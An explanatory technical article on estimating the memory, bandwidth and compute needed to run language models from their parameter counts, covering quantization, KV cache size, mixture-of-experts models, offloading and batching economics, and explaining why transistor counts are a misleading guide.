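# Estimating the hardware needed to run a neural network from its parameter count, and why counting transistors misleads

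## What running a neural network asks of the hardware

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers set during training. These numbers are called weights or parameters, and people usually measure a network's size by how many it has. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion weights. The largest downloadable models now have more than two trillion.

Running such a model means holding all of these numbers in a machine and repeatedly doing arithmetic with them, fast enough for somebody to use the result. The parameter count and three figures from a hardware data sheet are therefore most of what is needed to judge whether a machine can run the model: memory capacity (how many bytes it can hold), memory bandwidth (how many bytes a second it can move from memory to the arithmetic circuits) and arithmetic speed. Data sheets often also give the number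 of transistors, the tiny electronic switches that make up a chip, but that number is a poor guide to what the chip can run.

### From weights to words

A language model works on tokens, units of text about as long as a short word or part of one. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one of the likely tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

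The model represents each token as a vector, a row of numbers. In Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?*, an introductory guide from the Belgian chip-research institute, describes each layer as an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token by itself. Nearly all the work in both parts is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and the numbers in these grids are the weights.

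The feed-forward part of one Llama layer has three matrices, each 4,096 by 14,336. That makes 58.7 million weights per matrix, and 5.6 billion for the three matrices across all 32 layers. The attention matrices add 1.3 billion, and the two tables that convert tokens to vectors and back add 1.1 billion. The total is 8.0 billion, which is the "8B" in the model's name.

Take one of the matrices that turn 4,096 numbers into 14,336. To get a single output number, the hardware multiplies each of the 4,096 inputs by its own weight and adds up the products. It does this 14,336 times with different weights, so every weight in the matrix takes part exactly once. One multiplication and one addition make two floating-point operations, or FLOPs. The general rule in How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of an online textbook, is two FLOPs per weight per token, which comes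 to about 117 million FLOPs for this matrix and roughly 16 billion for the whole model. (FLOP/s, with the stroke, is a speed: operations per second.)

The layers have to run in order because simple nonlinear functions sit between the matrix multiplications. These functions take little computation, but, as *The Computer Architecture of AI (in 2024)* explains, they prevent the matrices from being merged into one smaller multiplication.

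Each weight is stored in the machine's main memory as a string of bits. The length of the string, commonly 16, 8 or 4 bits, is the weight's precision, and a lower precision means fewer bytes to store and move. When the computation reaches the weight's layer, the hardware copies the weight, along with millions of its neighbours, to the arithmetic circuits. One circuit multiplies it by one number from the token's vector and adds the product to a running sum. Other weights then replace the copy, while the original stays in memory unchanged. Patel and Singh (2026) explain in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that when a model is writing for one user, each weight fetched from memory is used only once before the hardware has to fetch it again for the next token.

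Training takes much more memory than running the finished model, because it must also store the data used to correct the weights. For a model with 13 billion parameters, How To Scale Your Model estimates that training needs about 40 GB for the weights, 100 GB for the optimizer's data and about 2,500 GB for intermediate results. Running the finished model takes one 26 GB copy of the weights at 16 bits.

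### The chip and its memory

An accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of neural networks. The most common kind is the GPU, which began as a graphics processor. A GPU has thousands of circuits that multiply and add small blocks of numbers at the same time, but the chip itself can't store a large model.

The weights are therefore stored in separate memory near the processor. Avishek Biswas, then a graduate student at MIT, told insideHPC (2018) that memory and processor are usually separate, with data moving back and forth between them. In data centres, this memory is mostly HBM (high-bandwidth memory), which consists of stacked memory chips. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes the standard layout as several such stacks around one large processor chip. On a consumer graphics card, the separate memory is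 called VRAM.

Cerebras and Groq tried to do without the separate memory by filling very large chips with SRAM, the fast memory that sits among the arithmetic circuits. According to Ma and Patterson, language models soon outgrew the SRAM, and both companies had to add external memory.

According to NVIDIA's published figures, the separate memory of its Blackwell Ultra GPU holds 288 GB and can send up to 8 terabytes a second to the processor. Reading the full memory once therefore takes at least 36 milliseconds, and a model may need such a reading for every token. The arithmetic circuits are much faster. They perform 5 petaFLOP/s (5 million billion operations a second) on 8-bit numbers and 15 on 4-bit numbers, so an arithmetic speed is not very informative unless the precision is also given.

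Moving a number also takes far more energy than computing with it. Patel and Singh cite 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits from separate memory, compared with a few picojoules for one operation on the chip. Those figures come from a manufacturing process several generations old, so the exact ratio is only a rough guide, but they report that the gap has not narrowed in step with improvements in logic circuits.

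### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A request to a language model has two phases, and they load the hardware very differently.

The first is prefill, in which the model processes the user's prompt all at once. All the tokens are already available, so the software can stack their vectors into a matrix. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the hardware can use each weight it loads from memory for 1,000 multiplications. This keeps the arithmetic circuits busy, and their speed usually determines how long prefill takes.

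The second phase is decode, in which the model writes its answer one token at a time. The software keeps intermediate results in a store called the KV cache to avoid reprocessing the earlier text. Each new token depends on the one before it, so the hardware can't process the tokens of a single user's answer together. It uses each weight it reads from memory for only one multiplication before moving on to the next. The circuits therefore sit idle most of the time, and memory bandwidth limits the speed.

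Most people notice decode more than prefill because words appear on the screen during decode. Existing hardware is also less suited to decode. Prefill resembles training, and Ma and Patterson point out that manufacturers have historically made inference systems, which run models, by scaling down training systems.

### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

The discussion so far has assumed a dense model, which uses every weight for every token and can be described by one parameter count. Most of the largest open-weight models (those with published weights) are now mixture-of-experts models, which need two parameter counts.

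In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Mistral's Mixtral 8×7B has eight experts per layer and uses two. It has 46.7 billion parameters in total, of which 12.9 billion are active, meaning used for any one token. The difference of 33.8 billion is the six unused experts in each layer, so one expert, counted across all layers, has about 5.6 billion parameters, and the parts that every token uses have about 1.6 billion. Reading "8×7B" as 56 billion parameters overstates the total because it counts those shared parts eight times.

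Such a model does about as much arithmetic as a 13-billion-parameter one, but it must keep all its experts in memory because the router chooses among them for each token and any of them may come next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts Mixtral's requirement at the memory of a 47-billion-parameter model and the computation of a 13-billion-parameter one.

Newer models have a much wider gap between their total weights and the weights they use for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) presents a Pro model that uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights per token. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. It was the largest open-weight model at that point, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), and its router selects 16 of 896 experts. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) lists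 a much smaller model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which uses 4 of 32 experts.

| Model | Kind | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | dense | 8 billion | 8 billion | 100% | Patel and Singh |
| Llama 3 70B | dense | 70 billion | 70 billion | 100% | Patel and Singh |
| GPT-3 | dense | 175 billion | 175 billion | 100% | Patel and Singh |
| gpt-oss-20b | mixture of experts | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion | 17% | *Pruning and Distilling* |
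| Mixtral 8×7B | mixture of experts | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion | 28% | Patel and Singh |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | mixture of experts | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | mixture of experts | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Kimi K3 | mixture of experts | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* |

Mixtral and DeepSeek-V4-Flash do nearly the same amount of arithmetic with their weights for each token, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash needs six times the memory at equal precision. Estimating the hardware for a mixture-of-experts model therefore requires knowing whether a given parameter count covers all the parameters or only those used for each token.

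The leading closed models usually have no published parameter count. Patel and Singh cite a reported figure of about 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, which OpenAI has not confirmed. A hardware estimate for such a model starts from a guess, and care in the later steps can't correct an error in that guess.

### What an estimate has to answer

Whether a model fits on a device depends on the device's memory capacity and the model's total parameter count. If it doesn't fit, the owner needs more devices or a smaller model, so Ma and Patterson treat memory capacity as what determines the minimum hardware.

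How fast does it answer one user? Here memory bandwidth and active parameters matter most, because of the way decode works.

A device can serve several users at once by handling their requests in the same step, which gets more work out of each weight it fetches. The number of requests handled together is the batch size. As it grows, arithmetic speed starts to matter, and so does spare memory, because each user needs a separate KV cache. According to imec, adding users raises the machine's total output but slows the answer each user sees.

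A new GPU can improve memory capacity or bandwidth without improving the other. Blackwell Ultra has 50% more memory than the standard Blackwell GPU but the same bandwidth, so it can hold larger models but has the same speed limit for models that already fit. NVIDIA's next GPU, Rubin, has the same 288 GB of memory as Blackwell Ultra, but its bandwidth is up to 22 terabytes per second, compared with 8. It can't hold a larger model, but it could generate text for one user nearly three times as fast.

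When a model must be split across several chips, the delay in passing results between them also matters. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the limits of decode speed, includes this delay in its description of a machine, along with capacity, bandwidth and arithmetic.

### The transistor shortcut

These estimates require several numbers and some care in matching each to the right parameter count. A shortcut is to compare only the chip's transistor count with the model's weight count, on the assumption that a chip with N transistors can run a model with N weights.

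If a neural network needed one transistor per weight, NVIDIA's Hopper GPU, with 80 billion transistors, could run Llama 3 70B. Rubin, with 336 billion, could run DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights. Kimi K3 would need nine Rubin chips.

Counting transistors is attractive partly because the answers sound reasonable. Transistor counts for a single large chip and parameter counts for many well-known models both now run to tens or hundreds of billions, so it is easy to assume they measure similar things. Both numbers are also easy to find. Manufacturers put transistor counts near the top of their announcements, and the press repeats them. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's new six-trillion transistor Vera Rubin 'superchip' for AI* gives the count in its headline, next to the 92 billion of a gaming card. Hardware makers also advertise with parameter counts. NVIDIA sells the DGX Spark, a desktop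 machine, as able to work with models of up to 200 billion parameters.

People were comparing transistors to brain cells before today's language models existed. One chart in SoftBank (2015), a set of slides from the Japanese technology investor, equates "number of cells" with number of transistors. Total Telecom (2017) reported a prediction by SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, that by 2018 a processor would have more transistors than a human brain has neurons. He put the number of neurons at 30 billion.

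In *How We'll Reach a 1 Trillion Transistor GPU* (2024), Mark Liu, then chairman of the chip manufacturer TSMC, and Philip Wong, its chief scientist, wrote that the capability of an AI system is "directly proportional to the number of transistors integrated into that system". That sentence is about whole systems and doesn't mention weights, so the shortcut of counting one transistor per weight goes further than they did. They also forecast a GPU with more than a trillion transistors within a decade. Anyone who accepts the shortcut can take that forecast to mean that a trillion-parameter model will run on a single GPU within that decade.

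## Whether a model fits: from parameter count to gigabytes

The transistor shortcut puts Kimi K3 on nine Rubin chips. Counting bytes gives a different answer, and one that depends on the precision. A Rubin chip has 288 GB of memory, so the model's 2.8 trillion weights need five chips at 4 bits each and twenty at 16 bits. The full calculation has three terms:

memory = total parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8 + KV cache + runtime overhead

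Dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes, so the first term is the size of the weights. The KV cache holds the intermediate results for the text so far. Runtime overhead is everything else that has to be in memory at the same time: working space for the current step, the software's buffers and, on a personal computer, the operating system and other open programs.

For the weights alone, a billion parameters take 2 GB at 16 bits, 1 GB at 8 bits and half a gigabyte at 4.

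| Model size | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

One 288 GB GPU can hold the 70-billion-parameter model at any of these precisions. The trillion-parameter model needs seven such GPUs at 16 bits, four at 8 bits and two at 4 bits. These counts cover only the weights, and processing a prompt takes additional memory.

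### Why a 4-bit model takes about 5 bits

Real 4-bit files are larger than the estimates in the last column. Ollama, a program for running models locally, offers Llama 3.3 70B as a 43 GB download, while the formula gives 35 GB. Engadget's *What hardware does your PC need to run a local AI model?* lists two more files from the same library, Llama 3.1 8B at 4.9 GB and gpt-oss-20b at 14 GB. Dividing file size by parameter count gives about 4.9 bits per weight for the two Llama models and a little over 5 for gpt-oss-20b.

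Part of the excess comes from the way quantization works. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, far too few to represent all of a model's weights directly. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes how llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running models on ordinary computers, handles this. In its simplest 4-bit format, the program splits each matrix into blocks of 32 weights and chooses a scale factor for each block. It divides each weight by its block's scale factor, rounds the result to a whole number between −8 and 7, and stores that number. If the scale factor is 0.01, a weight of 0.034 is stored as 3, and at run time the program multiplies 3 by 0.01 to get 0.03, a rounding error of 0.004.

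The file also has to contain the scale factors. If each block of 32 weights shares one 16-bit factor, that adds half a bit per weight. This accounts for the 8.50 bits per weight listed for the 8-bit format in *quantize*, the guide to llama.cpp's conversion tool. Larger blocks save space. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) reports 4.125 bits per weight for its 4-bit models, which is consistent with a 16-bit factor shared by 128 weights. But the largest weight in a block determines the rounding step for the whole block, so in a larger block, one unusually large weight reduces the precision of more weights.

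The rest of the excess comes from parts of the model that developers leave at higher precision, such as the tables that convert tokens to vectors. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the 19.1 billion expert weights in the feed-forward parts of gpt-oss-20b take 4.25 bits each, or 10.2 GB in total. If the other 1.8 billion weights take 16 bits each, they add 3.6 GB, and the total of 13.8 GB agrees with the published file size. Fewer than a tenth of the weights therefore take up a quarter of the file. In gpt-oss-120b, the higher-precision parts make up less than 2% of the model, and the average falls to about 4.5 bits per weight.

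The labels on files are only a rough guide to bits per weight. In Llama 3.1 8B, the common 4-bit format Q4_K_M takes 4.89 bits per weight, and the "3-bit" Q3_K_M takes 4.00. For planning, 5 bits per weight is a safer assumption than 4, but the actual file size is better than either. llama.cpp loads the whole file, so the weights take as much memory as disk space. Software often reports sizes in GiB, which are 7% larger than GB, so llama.cpp's 4.58 GiB for Llama 3.1 8B and Ollama's 4.9 GB are the same size.

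### What quantization costs in quality

Removing one bit doubles the rounding step, which roughly quadruples the average squared error. The effect on the model's answers is much less regular. Kurt converted Llama 3.1 8B into 13 formats and ran five benchmarks on each, covering school mathematics, common sense, instruction following, general knowledge and truthfulness. Kurt also measured perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text (lower is better). The table combines some of these results with llama.cpp's size figures.

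| Format | Actual bits per weight | File size | Benchmark average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F16 (original) | 16.0 | 16.1 GB | 69.47 | 7.32 |
| Q8_0 | 8.5 | 8.5 GB | 69.41 | 7.33 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.7 | 5.7 GB | 69.36 | 7.40 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.9 | 4.9 GB | 69.15 | 7.56 |
| Q3_K_M | 4.0 | 4.0 GB | 68.07 | 7.96 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.6 | 3.7 GB | 65.49 | 8.96 |

Down to about 5 bits, the differences in the benchmark average are too small to be meaningful. Two of the 5-bit formats scored slightly above the original, which Kurt cautions may be noise. The smallest format scores clearly lower, with the largest drop in mathematics, from 77.6 to 68.3.

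A quantized model can behave differently from the original even when its benchmark scores hold steady. llama.cpp's *Perplexity* page reports how often the two versions of Llama 3 8B, a slightly older model, have the same most likely next token. They match 97.7% of the time in the 8-bit format, 91.9% in Q4_K_M and 71.1% in a format labelled 2-bit. For Llama 2 7B, the previous generation, the 2-bit figure is 85.6%. A quality estimate made on one model may therefore be too high for the next.

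Reasoning models are a harder test because they write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, which gives small errors more chances to build up. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) compared several quantization methods on models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. At 16 bits, the smallest, Qwen3-4B, averaged 72.5% on six reasoning tests. At 4 bits, simple rounding lowered its average to 61.2%, but four other, more careful methods kept it between 70.7% and 73.2%. At 3 bits, it scored between 45.7% and 67.1%, depending on the method. Qwen3-30B lost less than a point at 4 bits and between 0.1 and 10.4 points at 3 bits. Most of the tests had only 100 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little.

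In the same experiments, Qwen3-4B quantized with the four careful methods wrote 5% to 12% more reasoning tokens at 4 bits than at 16, and 25% to 292% more at 3 bits. In one test the 4-bit model took 292 seconds where the original took 285, even though 4-bit weights normally make each token faster to generate. The extra tokens also take up space in the KV cache, which offsets some of the memory saved on weights.

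Ordinary quantization mostly fails at 2 bits. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* reports that the perplexity of Llama 3.2 3B under GPTQ, a standard method that adjusts the remaining weights to make up for each rounding error, rises from 11.0 at 16 bits to 12.0 at about 4 bits and 15.2 at about 3, then jumps to 358 at about 2. Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) found in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* that 2-bit models often get stuck in loops and run out of tokens before finishing. The 2-bit Qwen3-8B scored 17.2% on the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark. Detecting the loops and bringing in 16-bit support where needed raised the score to 74.2%. If that support requires keeping a 16-bit copy of the weights in memory, though, it won't help someone who chose 2 bits to make the model fit.

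More training works better, because the weights can adapt to the coarser values. In quantization-aware training, the software simulates low-precision arithmetic while it trains the model. *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026) reports that a 2-bit Qwen3-4B scored 78.3% on MATH-500 with this method, compared with 4.8% under GPTQ. At 3 bits, the same model still averaged about 8 points below its 16-bit version across the benchmarks. Training a large model is expensive, so most people who download one can't do this themselves.

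Some developers now quantize their models before release. OpenAI converted the expert weights of both gpt-oss models to a 4-bit format during post-training, the stage that follows the main training run. It released the models in that form, so its published scores presumably already include any loss from quantization. Converting such a model to 4-bit saves almost no memory, because most of its weights are already 4-bit.

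### The KV cache

The weights take the same amount of memory however long the conversation gets. The KV cache grows with every token in it.

In each layer, the attention part computes two rows of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To write the next token, the model compares the current position with the keys of all earlier tokens to find the relevant ones, and then mixes in their values. Keys and values don't change once the model has computed them, so the software stores them. A layer has several sets of them, called key-value heads, and the length of one row is the head dimension. The size of the cache follows directly:

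bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads with a dimension of 128. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per number, gangmuk's engineering notes, *Memory bandwidth and latency for KV load*, give a cache size of 131,072 bytes per token. A "128K" context is also 131,072 tokens, so the cache for a full context takes 17.2 GB. That is more than the 16.1 GB of weights at 16 bits, and three and a half times the size of the 4-bit file.

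The next table applies the formula to three Llama models, using gangmuk's figures for the cache and llama.cpp's for the weights.

| Model | 4-bit weights | Cache per token | Cache for 8,192 tokens | Cache for 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.9 GB | 131,072 bytes | 1.1 GB | 17.2 GB |
| Llama 3 70B | 43.1 GB | 327,680 bytes | 2.7 GB | 42.9 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 249.1 GB | 516,096 bytes | 4.2 GB | 67.6 GB |

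The largest model has fifty times as many weights as the smallest but needs only four times as much cache. Long documents are therefore a proportionally bigger problem for small models on small machines.

These figures would be much larger without grouped-query attention. A layer also has query heads, which do the comparing, and in older designs each query head had its own keys and values. Llama 3 8B has 32 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, so four query heads share each set of keys and values, and the cache is a quarter of the size it would be without sharing. Llama 2 13B has a separate key-value head for each of its 40 query heads and needs 819,200 bytes per token, about six times as much as Llama 3 8B. According to How To Scale Your Model, sharing has little effect on output quality.

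Compressed attention shrinks the cache by storing one shorter row of numbers per token in each layer and reconstructing the keys and values from it when they are needed. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention is the best-known design of this type. Llama 3 8B stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer. A row of 512 would shrink the cache by another factor of four but require some extra arithmetic.

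Designers can also limit how far back some layers attend. In the gpt-oss models, every other layer attends only to the last 128 tokens, so its cache stops growing at that length. For gpt-oss-20b, this cuts the cache for a full context from 6.4 GB to 3.2 GB. The formula above has to treat such layers separately, counting no more tokens than the layer can attend to. In *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculated that the simple formula overstated the cache for two of Google's Gemma 4 models by factors of 10.7 and 13.7 with about 16,000 tokens of text.

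The cache can be quantized too. Storing it at 8 bits would shrink Llama 3 8B's full-context cache from 17.2 GB to 8.6 GB. *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that the methods together can make a cache more than ten times smaller than in the original design, leaving aside any effect on quality.

On a server, the users' separate caches add up quickly. The same textbook gives the example of Llama 2 13B running on eight of Google's TPU accelerators, which together have 137 GB of memory. The weights take 26 GB at 16 bits, and each user with 8,192 tokens of text adds 6.7 GB, so sixteen users nearly fill the memory. If the model had a fifth as many key-value heads, 64 users would fit easily.

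### Mixture-of-experts models need room for every expert

Using the active parameter count instead of the total can make the estimate far too small. gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion weights for each token. At 4.25 bits per weight, the active weights alone would take 2.7 GB, less memory than many phones have. The actual file, with all the experts, is 65 GB.

Kimi K2.6, Moonshot AI's open-weight model from April 2026, has about 1 trillion parameters. Unsloth, which publishes compressed versions of open models, estimates that it needs around 600 GB at 4-bit, according to Engadget. That is 4.8 bits per weight, in line with the Llama files. For Kimi K3, Engadget gives about 1.4 TB for the weights and cites an estimate that they would barely fit on a server with eight GPUs. Eight standard Blackwell GPUs, with 192 GB each, have about 1.5 TB of memory, so little would remain for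 the caches. Eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs have 2.3 TB, which would leave much more room for them.

Adding experts doesn't enlarge the KV cache, since the cache belongs to the attention part of each layer. The cache for gpt-oss-120b takes only 4.8 GB for a full 131,072-token context at 16 bits. The weights and cache together take 70 GB, which supports OpenAI's statement that the model fits on a single 80 GB GPU.

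The smaller model is a tighter fit. OpenAI says that gpt-oss-20b runs on systems with as little as 16 GB of memory. Its weights and the cache for a full context total 17.0 GB. The 16 GB graphics card that Qiu and colleagues used has a reported capacity of 17.1 GB in decimal gigabytes, so the weights and cache would fit only if the software needed almost no working space. With a few thousand tokens, the cache is small, so OpenAI's claim is reasonable.

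### When the model doesn't fit

It's risky to choose a machine whose memory the weights would fill completely. The model's intermediate results usually take little space. How To Scale Your Model puts one set at about 80 MB for Llama 2 13B with an 8,000-token prompt. But buffers and other programs can add much more. Ollama's rule of thumb, as Engadget reports it, is 8 GB of system memory for a 7-billion-parameter model, 16 GB for 13 billion and 32 GB for 33 billion. At 4.9 bits per weight, the weights leave between a third and a half of that memory for everything else.

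Qiu and colleagues had a much smaller margin when they tried a 63.4 GB version of gpt-oss-120b on a MacBook with 64 GB of memory. Both attempts failed while the software was processing the prompt. The same file ran without problems on a 128 GB Mac. The error message didn't show that the MacBook had run out of memory, so they don't claim it did, but it is hard to see how the model could have run well there.

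One way to run a model too large for a single device is to split it across several. Each device keeps its share of the weights in memory, and the devices exchange only intermediate results, which are much smaller. Nearly all of their combined memory is usable. Two 80 GB GPUs can hold Llama 3 70B at 16 bits with about 20 GB left over, enough for a context of roughly 60,000 tokens, ignoring overhead.

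The cheaper remedy is offloading, which keeps part of the model in system memory or even on disk. The model then runs, but the slowest part of the machine limits how quickly it can produce each token. gangmuk lists bandwidths of 2,000 GB/s for the memory of an NVIDIA A100, 64 GB/s for a current connection between graphics card and system memory, and 5 to 7 GB/s for a solid-state disk.

Suppose a graphics card has 24 GB of memory as fast as the A100's, and its owner wants to run the 43 GB version of Llama 3.3 70B. About 23 GB of the weights fit on the card, and the other 20 GB must be stored elsewhere. If the whole model fit on the card, reading the weights would take 0.02 seconds per token. With the 20 GB in system memory, it would take 0.32 seconds, so keeping less than half of the model off the card makes it fifteen times slower. With the 20 GB on disk, each token would take almost three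 seconds.

Programs such as llama.cpp can avoid the transfer by having the computer's main processor calculate the layers that are in system memory. That memory's bandwidth then limits the speed, and it is still several times lower than a graphics card's. Part of a model may also be in system memory without the owner knowing. Qiu and colleagues asked for every layer to run on their graphics card, but they couldn't rule out that Windows had moved part of the largest models to system memory. The same thing may have happened when a model seems to fit but runs unusually slowly.

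Offloading slows mixture-of-experts models much less than dense ones, because each token uses only a few of the experts. In gpt-oss-120b, the parts that every token uses take about 4 GB and can stay on a small graphics card, while the experts take 61 GB and can go into system memory. For each token, the router picks 4 of the 128 experts in each layer, about 1.9 GB of weights in all. Transferring these from system memory at 64 GB/s would take 0.03 seconds, which allows at most 33 tokens a second. Reading them from a disk at 7 GB/s would take 0.27 seconds, which allows fewer than four tokens a second. A dense model of the same size and precision would have to fetch more than thirty times as much data for every token.

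## How fast it runs: memory bandwidth, arithmetic and links between chips

The offloading estimates divided the bytes needed for each token by the speed of the memory holding them. The same division gives the speed of a model that fits on one chip, provided the arithmetic keeps up. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a paper from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines the two limits in one formula:

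time per token = the larger of (bytes per weight × parameters ÷ bandwidth) and (2 × parameters × batch size ÷ FLOP/s)

The left-hand expression is the time to read every weight once. The right-hand expression is the time to do the arithmetic, which takes one multiplication and one addition per weight for each request in the batch. Each step produces one new token for every request in the batch.

The formula takes the larger time instead of the sum because a chip can read and calculate simultaneously. While the circuits work on one part of a matrix, the memory is already sending the next. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), which presents the LIMINAL model, assumes nearly perfect overlap because the chip needs the weights in a predictable pattern. Real software overlaps reading and calculation less well, so the formula gives a best-case time.

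For example, NVIDIA lists its H100, a data-centre GPU, with 80 GB of memory, 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 1,979 teraFLOP/s of 16-bit arithmetic. That last figure assumes that two of every four weights are zero, so that the chip can skip them. The better figure for estimates is 989 teraFLOP/s, which Spheron, a GPU vendor, gives for ordinary weights.

Llama 3 8B has 16 GB of weights at 16 bits, and an H100 takes 4.8 milliseconds to read them for each token. The arithmetic for one token takes 0.016 milliseconds. A single user therefore gets at most 209 tokens a second, and the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time. Doubling the chip's arithmetic speed would not raise that limit, but using the 4.9 GB version of the model would raise it to about 680 tokens a second.

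During prefill, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights. A 1,000-token prompt from one user goes through the model as a batch of 1,000. Reading the weights still takes 4.8 milliseconds, but the arithmetic now takes 16, so faster memory wouldn't help.

*SPAD* (2025) simulates an H100 with half its cores to test how much decode depends on arithmetic. Decode took only 22% longer. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, it would have taken no longer, so the cores do matter for some of the work, but much less than their share of the chip suggests.

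### The batch size at which the two limits meet

Adding users lengthens the arithmetic and leaves the time for reading weights unchanged. At some batch size the two are equal:

bytes per weight × parameters ÷ bandwidth = 2 × parameters × batch size ÷ FLOP/s

The parameter count appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

b* = bytes per weight × FLOP/s ÷ (2 × bandwidth)

For an H100 at 16 bits, b* is 2 × 989 trillion ÷ (2 × 3.35 trillion), or about 295. By this simple estimate, an H100 can serve a dense model of any size to 295 people as quickly as to one. Each additional user beyond that slows everyone down without making tokens cheaper.

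| Chip | Precision | FLOP/s | Bandwidth | b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 16 bits | 312 trillion | 2.04 TB/s | 153 |
| TPU v5e | 16 bits | 197 trillion | 0.82 TB/s | 240 |
| H100 | 16 bits | 989 trillion | 3.35 TB/s | 295 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 8 bits | 5,000 trillion | 8 TB/s | 313 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 4 bits | 15,000 trillion | 8 TB/s | 469 |

The precision of the arithmetic can differ from the precision of the stored weights. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of a TPU v5e that stores weights at 8 bits but calculates at 16. The weights load twice as fast as 16-bit weights would, but the arithmetic is no faster, so b* drops from 240 to 120.

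It is less clear how the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth has changed over time. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX and previously worked on Google's TPUs, says in a filmed blackboard lecture (Dwarkesh's *Reiner Pope*) that it is around 300 for most GPUs and has been reasonably stable from the A100 to the B100. At 16 bits, however, it nearly doubled between the A100 and the H100. Ma and Patterson report that between 2012 and 2022 the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs grew 80-fold while their bandwidth grew 17-fold. Either way, newer chips are no better balanced for a single user.

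### What batching does to the cost

Renting a GPU costs the same whether it serves one user or 295. At Erdil's assumed price of $2 an hour, one person using Llama 3 8B on an H100 at 209 tokens a second pays at least $2.65 per million tokens. If 295 people shared the chip, a million tokens would cost less than a cent. Real services save less than this, mainly because of the KV cache, but the size of the saving explains why they batch requests.

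A private owner has no other users to share the machine with, which leaves some of its arithmetic capacity unused. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) points out that the owner can't avoid paying for that capacity. A large model needs several GPUs just for their memory, and each GPU comes with its full set of arithmetic circuits. For private use, memory capacity and bandwidth therefore matter more than FLOP/s, unless the owner expects to use long prompts.

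A service has to decide how long users should wait. Pope compares the batches to trains that leave on a fixed schedule, typically every 20 milliseconds. Each batch takes the requests that are ready and starts even if it isn't full. A request that just misses one batch waits up to 20 milliseconds for the next and another 20 for the result.

Each step takes roughly as long as a GPU needs to read its whole memory once, which is 24 milliseconds for an H100. A longer step would only leave time to read the same weights and caches again, which has no benefit. A shorter step means smaller batches and a higher cost per token. Pope gives this as the main reason some companies charge six times as much for a "fast mode" that is two and a half times as fast.

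Providers charge three to five times as much for an output token (decode) as for a prompt token (prefill), according to *Write-up of Reiner Pope's Lecture* (Solmaz, 2026), an AI-assisted summary. The formula predicts that output will be more expensive, since prefill does far more arithmetic with each weight it reads. But prices also include a margin, so they aren't a measurement of the hardware.

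### Reading the KV cache

For every new token, the chip also has to read the user's KV cache, and batching doesn't reduce this cost because users don't share caches. How To Scale Your Model adds it as a separate term:

time per token = batch size × cache per user ÷ bandwidth + the larger of the two earlier times

For one user of Llama 3 8B with 8,192 tokens of text, the cache adds 0.3 milliseconds to the 4.8 milliseconds the H100 takes per token. With a full context of 131,072 tokens, it adds 5.1 milliseconds, and the maximum speed falls to about 100 tokens a second, from 209 without the cache.

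The effect is much stronger with many users. The textbook calculates the best possible speeds for Llama 2 13B on eight TPU v5e chips when each user has 8,192 tokens of text, then repeats this with caches a fifth of the size.

| Users | Time per token | Total tokens per second | Time per token, smaller cache | Total tokens per second, smaller cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 ms | 201 | 4.2 ms | 240 |
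| 16 | 20.3 ms | 788 | 7.2 ms | 2,212 |
| 64 | 69.3 ms | 923 | 17.0 ms | 3,757 |
| 240 | 249 ms | 964 | 53.0 ms | 4,529 |

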